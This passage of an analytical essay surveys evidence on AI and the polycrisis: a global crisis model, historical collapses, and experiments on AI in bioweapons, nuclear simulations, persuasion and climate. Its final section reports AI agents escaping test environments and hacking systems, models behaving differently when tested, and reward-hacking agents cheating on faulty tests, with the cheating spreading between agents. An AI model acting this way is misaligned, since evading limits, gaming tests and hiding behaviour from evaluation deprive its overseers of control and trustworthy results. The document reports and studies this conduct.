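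The results have since changed. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports ten stable worlds and highlights four, including a new "High-tech Autocracy". Without intervention, the present world in the model moves towards one called "Deterioration". About 67,000 worlds now lead to "Hope".

These counts are not probabilities, because every combination counts equally, however implausible it is as a starting point. The counts also depend on the rule for changing an unstable world. In the two-system example, changing both systems at once would make the two unstable worlds turn into each other forever. The 2025 results came from changing every inconsistent system at once, whereas *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) changes one at a time and allows only certain moves. The number of worlds leading to Hope rose from 11,118 to 51,733 between those versions, though revised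 scores may explain some of the increase. According to *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar on the model, Homer-Dixon acknowledged that these rules affect the outcome and called the model "somewhat crude".

AI has no system of its own in the model. The closest system is information technology, whose three states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. In the 2025 results, the largest branches of Illiberal Decline have unmanaged rollout, Mad Max has limited rollout and Hope has managed rollout. But two of the stable worlds combine managed rollout with international war, so managed rollout isn't enough to produce a good outcome.

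These categories describe how societies deploy technology. None of the 45 states represents an AI system that pursues its own goals or takes power, so the model could not produce an AI takeover whatever scores the team entered. The absence of a takeover from the stable outcomes is therefore no evidence against a standalone catastrophe. The model is better suited to studying whether badly managed technology helps keep the world in a bad state, though the result depends on the team's judgements.

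Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect the errors in those judgements to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. That is optimistic for a small team whose members may share assumptions, as they partly concede by testing the model for bias and planning to let others enter their own scores. They also had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produce its own matrix after training it on their model's structure. Claude's scores matched theirs exactly in 40% of cases and came within one point in 86%. Its matrix gave six stable worlds, five of them bad and one almost identical to Hope. It is mildly reassuring that Hope reappeared, but Claude had learned the team's framework and probably much of the same literature, so this was hardly an independent test.

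### Lessons from past collapses

Luke Kemp, who helped build the model, has also studied how past societies collapsed. He is a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where work on AI and polycrisis overlaps. Constantin Arnscheidt, also at the centre, contributed to its *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap*, a joint project with the Cascade Institute and two German institutes. Arnscheidt (2025) points out that researchers often study nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI in isolation, although all three arise within one interconnected global system.

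For *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp compiled a dataset of 300 states from the past five thousand years. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes two main patterns. A state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and stays high afterwards. Signs of growing inequality, such as wider differences in house size and richer elite graves, preceded decline in almost every case. At Çatalhöyük, an early town in what is now Turkey, economists estimate that a standard measure of inequality doubled over three centuries. People abandoned the town within a few centuries.

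Kemp's explanation resembles the Cascade Institute's account of stresses and triggers. Elites compete for status and extract more from everyone else until a shock such as a rebellion or drought arrives, and by then they are too concerned with keeping power to respond well. If this is right, AI could make collapse more likely by concentrating wealth and power, even if it never malfunctioned. The historical pattern gives that worry only limited support. Inequality usually came before collapse, but this does not show how many unequal societies survived for centuries, or whether something else caused both.

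Kemp calls a society in which one group dominates others through violence a "Goliath". Such societies grow where rulers can seize resources, monopolise weapons and prevent people from leaving. Kemp thinks the modern world meets all three conditions, because rulers can seize resources such as data, monopolise weapons such as autonomous drones and use mass surveillance to make escape harder. One future he fears is a "Silicon Goliath", in which advanced algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

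By Wismayer's account, Kemp accuses the people who build AI of musing about human extinction while lobbying governments to obstruct regulation. He also argues that hierarchies of this kind, including today's corporations, promote people with psychopathic, narcissistic and manipulative traits. This theory about who gains power would apply whether AI worsened other crises or caused a catastrophe by itself. As a remedy, he proposes that randomly chosen citizens deliberate on dangerous decisions with the help of independent experts.

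Past collapses were often less terrible for ordinary people than for their rulers. Skeletons show that people around the Mediterranean grew taller after Rome declined, and Kemp says that most measures of quality of life in Somalia improved in the decade after its government fell in 1991. He expects a modern collapse to be worse because societies now depend on one another far more and possess nuclear weapons.

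None of the societies in Kemp's comparison had AI, and people survived all of their collapses. The historical record can therefore show how institutions become fragile, but it can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction because it contains no example of one. Kemp also describes how physicists warned, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, of a small chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. That danger would not have depended on fragile institutions. Kemp believes that a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans would almost certainly have refused to take the risk.

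## Experiments and observed events

Experiments and recent events can test parts of the arguments about AI. Researchers have looked for AI's effect on pandemics, war, public debate and climate change. They have also studied how AI systems behave when nobody intends harm. Each study deals with only one danger, so none tests the central claim of the polycrisis view, that entangled crises do more harm than separate ones.

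### Pandemics

One fear is that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. The tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

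Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

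Models have also improved since the trial. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold covers known types of weapon, while a higher one covers novel types. Anthropic was judging risk, not measuring what novices achieve, so its decision doesn't contradict the trial. But it suggests that a result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

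Even with a large effect in the laboratory, novices would have several more steps to complete before they could cause a catastrophe. The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Help for novices would also increase only the pandemic risk that comes from novices, not the risk from natural outbreaks or state weapons programmes. If novices accounted for a tenth of the total risk, for example, making them 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the total by 4%.

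### War

The most alarming results on war come from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

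In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for battlefield use. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession but never chose any. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

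There are good reasons to doubt that states would behave like this. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne suggests the models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But no humans played, so the games cannot show whether people would have been more cautious under the same rules.

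Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint than Payne did when they asked models one-off questions. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, although the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The one-off format probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results, since these models weren't trying to win a game against an opponent.

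The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, they got the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Payne ran every game in English, but Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Such inconsistent advice would be dangerous in a crisis, but not all of the errors would make war more likely.

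Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so AI is more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured whether leaders would follow its advice. Their experiments also do not settle Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument that AI could undermine deterrence by helping a state find its rival's missiles, a danger that would exist whatever chatbots recommended.

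### Public debate

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because researchers have run large randomised experiments on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

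The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product of these methods and did not make the models persuasive, because one model that the team told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

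Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. AI shifted opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against AI, the team limited it to the length and speed of human messages, and its advantage disappeared. This suggests that the advantage came from the volume of what AI wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The share of false claims made almost no difference to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

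The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later. A single conversation does not produce lasting control over anyone's opinions, but a campaign could repeat it.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that commentators have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and AI mattered much less than older influences such as politicians' own willingness to lie. Mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. The paper cites an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Researchers also pay people to take part in studies, whereas in ordinary life voters have to notice a message before it can persuade them.

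The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit this view. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) covered spending up to early October. Two weeks later, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns. Republicans still suffered heavy losses. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

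Talarico's victory alone doesn't show that the advertisements had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. The advertisements were also one-way messages, and in the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The midterms therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if many voters had long political conversations with a persuasive AI system.

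AI can also mislead people without changing how they vote. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Some legitimate outlets had published the stories by the time OpenAI reported, in October 2026, that it had stopped the operatives. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, also tested popular chatbots, which consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. However, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) adds that election officials need more money and expertise to deal with such material.

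Bales worries that people will become unable to agree on what is going wrong. A shift in opinion on one policy and an election result are both poor measures of that. The closest evidence is the finding that people could not tell when their partner was giving them false information, but nobody has shown that such failures make a society unable to respond to an emergency.

### Climate

AI uses electricity but could also help save energy. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected a rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Only part of that demand comes from AI. The agency expected emissions from data centres' electricity to grow from about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI spread very quickly.

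The agency also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as those that run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by around 5% in 2035. That would be several times what data centres emit. But companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on many industries adopting the tools, and the agency saw no momentum that would ensure they do. Cheaper energy services could also lead people to use more of them.

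Whichever effect is larger, it amounts to a few per cent of a problem with other causes. On these figures, AI's direct effect on emissions is a less plausible route to catastrophe than its possible effects on weapons or war.

### Failures of AI systems

Evidence for a standalone risk has to come from what AI systems do when nobody is using them to cause harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a journalist at The Atlantic describing swarms of agents that carried out "sophisticated hacking attacks" that summer. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access.

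These agents crossed limits their developers had set, and they needed no war or pandemic to do so. That supports one part of the argument that AI is a standalone risk. The incidents don't show that any agent was seeking power for itself, and OpenAI was still able to halt its own systems.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. Some of its findings concern how AI helps human attackers. Fattahi (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled hackers.

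The press release also reports that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which is more relevant to standalone risk. A misaligned model with this ability could pass a safety test and then behave differently after release, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The ability does not itself show that a model has dangerous goals.

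Failures can also spread from one AI system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

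Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission. The record may also show agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of agents cheating reached 30% within a few rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

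This kind of failure is like a standalone risk in that it starts within AI systems and needs no outside crisis, but its scale depends on how closely the systems are connected, as the harm in a polycrisis does. The stakes in these experiments were very low, and the cheating did not always spread. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment that included it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vulnerability to this contagion therefore differs between models, and better training may reduce it.

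How much time people have to fix such problems depends on the pace of AI progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The estimate also covers only one company and provides little evidence about work that is harder to specify.

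If the estimate is roughly right, Bales's assumption that change stays slow enough for humans to follow is less plausible. A government that takes two years to write a rule would face as much progress in that time as four years used to bring. Institutions would have less time to adapt to AI's effects on other crises, and any systems capable of a takeover would arrive sooner. Safety research would also go out of date faster. Hong and colleagues published their trial six months after its last session, and at the newer pace six months brings as much progress as a year used to.
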